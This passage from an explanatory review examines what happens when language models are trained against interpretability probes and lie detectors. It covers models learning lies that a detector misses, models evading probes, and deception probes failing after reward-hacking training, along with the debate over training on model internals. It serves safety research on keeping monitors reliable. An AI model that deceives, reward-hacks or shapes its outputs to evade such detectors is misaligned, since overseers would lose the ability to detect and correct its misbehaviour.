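Surprisingly, training on the classifier's choices damaged the probes' ability to detect toxicity more than training on the probes' own choices did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to follow a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. However, each result comes from a single run, and few toxic replies were left to detect, so the differences may be partly noise. The text classifier also measured the final toxicity, which gives training on its choices an advantage.

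To apply direct pressure, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss as a penalty. This barely helped, as the share of toxic replies rose to 35 percent with the penalty and 38 percent without it. The probes used in the loss became slightly less accurate, while new probes had an AUROC of at least 0.957, about the same as without the penalty.

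### When lie detectors make models honest

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when a lie can score higher than the truth. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a probe on 5 percent of the data to detect lies, then used its outputs to determine the labels for the rest. Truthful answers scored 1, detected lies −1, and undetected lies 2. This scoring imitates human graders who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it.

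They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these labels in two ways. DPO trained it on the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. The table gives three typical results.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
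| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to over 85 percent of answers when the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

The rewards help explain the difference. If a detector catches a share $p$ of lies, an average lie is worth

$$2(1 - p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

which is more than the 1 for telling the truth only if $p$ is below one third. A model that lied at random would therefore lose by lying when the detector caught 60 percent of lies. The GRPO models gained because they learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. GRPO lets a model try many answers and find out which ones score well, whereas DPO gives it only one fixed pair per question.

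With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90 percent of answers as undetected lies. This result depends on the original model being honest, because the penalty discourages moving away from that model. If the original model often misrepresented its sources, the penalty would help preserve that behavior.

When Cundy and Gleave tested the trained models, they ran the detector on the original model's hidden states, so the lies that evaded it differed in their text, not only in how the new model represented them. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure. It seems to have been enough for Prasad and colleagues partly because their model could always take the easy honest option of retracting a doubtful claim. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an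 undetected lie earned the highest reward.

Other evidence suggests that the incentive to evade a probe matters. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for misbehaving without triggering a probe, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe but not others.

### Drift without any pressure on the probe

A probe can stop working even if it is kept out of training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on the programming tasks with no probe penalty, using rewards that made hardcoding the best strategy. Deception probes fitted to other kinds of examples had an AUROC of about 0.99 before training, but between 0.38 and 0.66 on the hardcoded programs afterward. At 0.38, a probe given one honest and one cheating program scores the honest one as more deceptive about 62% of the time.

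Probes fitted after training to general examples of deception also failed, but a new probe fitted to examples of hardcoding had an AUROC of 1.00. The model still distinguished hardcoded programs from honest ones, but apparently no longer represented hardcoding as deceptive. Its stated views changed in the same direction. The share of responses that called hardcoding acceptable rose from 10–40 percent to 45–65 percent. Adding a probe penalty did not make the drift worse.

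Smaller changes also occur in training unrelated to deception. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a linear probe to read which item a prompt had paired with a given name. As a model went through reinforcement learning on programming, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe to the changed model raised accuracy to 0.792, about half of the loss, and a linear probe could no longer recover the rest.

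The damage depends on which tokens the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with versions that had undergone post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Probes for a passage's authorship transferred between the two versions with little loss when they read the passage itself. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, even probes fitted to the post-trained version did worse on at least one set of texts in four of six model families. A score computed from a summary's final token may therefore be more fragile than one computed from the article.

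A probe's threshold can also stop working after a model update, even if the probe still ranks prompts almost as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.006 in any comparison. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the problem.

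Losing a fixed score threshold would affect a system that declines to answer below it, but not best-of-N, which only needs the scores to rank outputs correctly. The collapse that Taufeeque and colleagues found is worse, because the ranking failed too. The attention heads that Nie and colleagues tested kept roughly the same ranking through training that didn't use them, but developers would be wise to test attention scores again after any update, even one that didn't train on the scores.

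### The dispute over training on internals

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never with the tools they use to inspect it. Developers use these tools to detect misbehavior, and training with them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

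The frozen probes that detected no harm while the models kept complying are a clear example of what Mowshowitz warned about. But his rule isn't enough to protect the tools, because the drift results show that training on outputs alone can also make a probe fail.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues for research on training with model internals without claiming that companies should use it in their largest models. He points out that every training target is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Experiments have to settle whether internal signals are worse targets than outputs. Internal signals might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

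Nanda also argues that a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behavior is to learn, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. This fits the experiments fairly well. Prasad and colleagues' model learned to retract doubtful claims, which is easy to do. The models with frozen probes shifted their hidden states past a fixed boundary instead of giving up harmful compliance, which would have been harder.

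He was more worried about probes that developers refit regularly, because repeated refitting might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. With a frozen probe, developers can fit a new one afterward. The Zurich and Tübingen study, published seven months later, is evidence against this worry for short training runs, since new linear probes still worked. It can't rule out the problem over thousands of steps, and the layers that became harder to read are a reason to keep checking.

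Several people objected in the comments on Nanda's essay. One argued that if bad behavior disappears after training on internals, developers can't tell whether the model has stopped or is hiding it, unless they have a separate detector. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to work unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that one can fail while others keep working. He also doubted that current tools were reliable enough to serve as a final test.

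Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models and thinks the straightforward approach is almost certainly a bad idea for them (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). He defends a different design based on the human brain, which in his view learns beliefs and desires in separate systems. A detector would read the beliefs, and its reward would change only the desires, so no gradient from the reward would directly alter the representations it reads.

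Language models have no such separation, because the same parameters shape what a model represents and what it does. Computing the reward from a frozen copy achieves something similar, since training can then change the hidden states that the probe reads only by changing the text. But Byrnes later added that even in his own design, if the system happens on a form of deception that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will reinforce it. The same indirect pressure made Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models dishonest.

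### Keeping some checks out of training

People on both sides of the dispute see value in keeping some checks out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, argues that training on stand-ins for good behavior can help produce it but also partly rewards hidden misbehavior, so developers need a way to tell good behavior from hidden misbehavior. Cundy and Gleave recommend separate monitoring for this reason, along with accurate detectors, a strong KL penalty and training methods that limit exploration.

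A second probe of the same kind may not be independent enough to serve as a check. In Wehner and Fritz's small experiment, probes kept out of training did about as well as new ones, so a few spare probes would have been a reasonable check. But in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, the general deception probes failed together because they relied on hardcoding resembling other kinds of deception. More probes fitted to the same examples would have given the same false reassurance.

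The same applies to attention scores. If a developer trains a model to attend to the article, a few attention heads left out of the reward would be a weak check, because their weights are computed from hidden states that the training has changed. Deletion tests and human checks for errors would be better checks, since neither uses attention weights.

Developers also have to limit how they use the held-out test results. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the test, that score will tend to overstate how good the model is (the winner's curse), even if the team never used the test in a reward. The team would need another test to find out how good the released model is.
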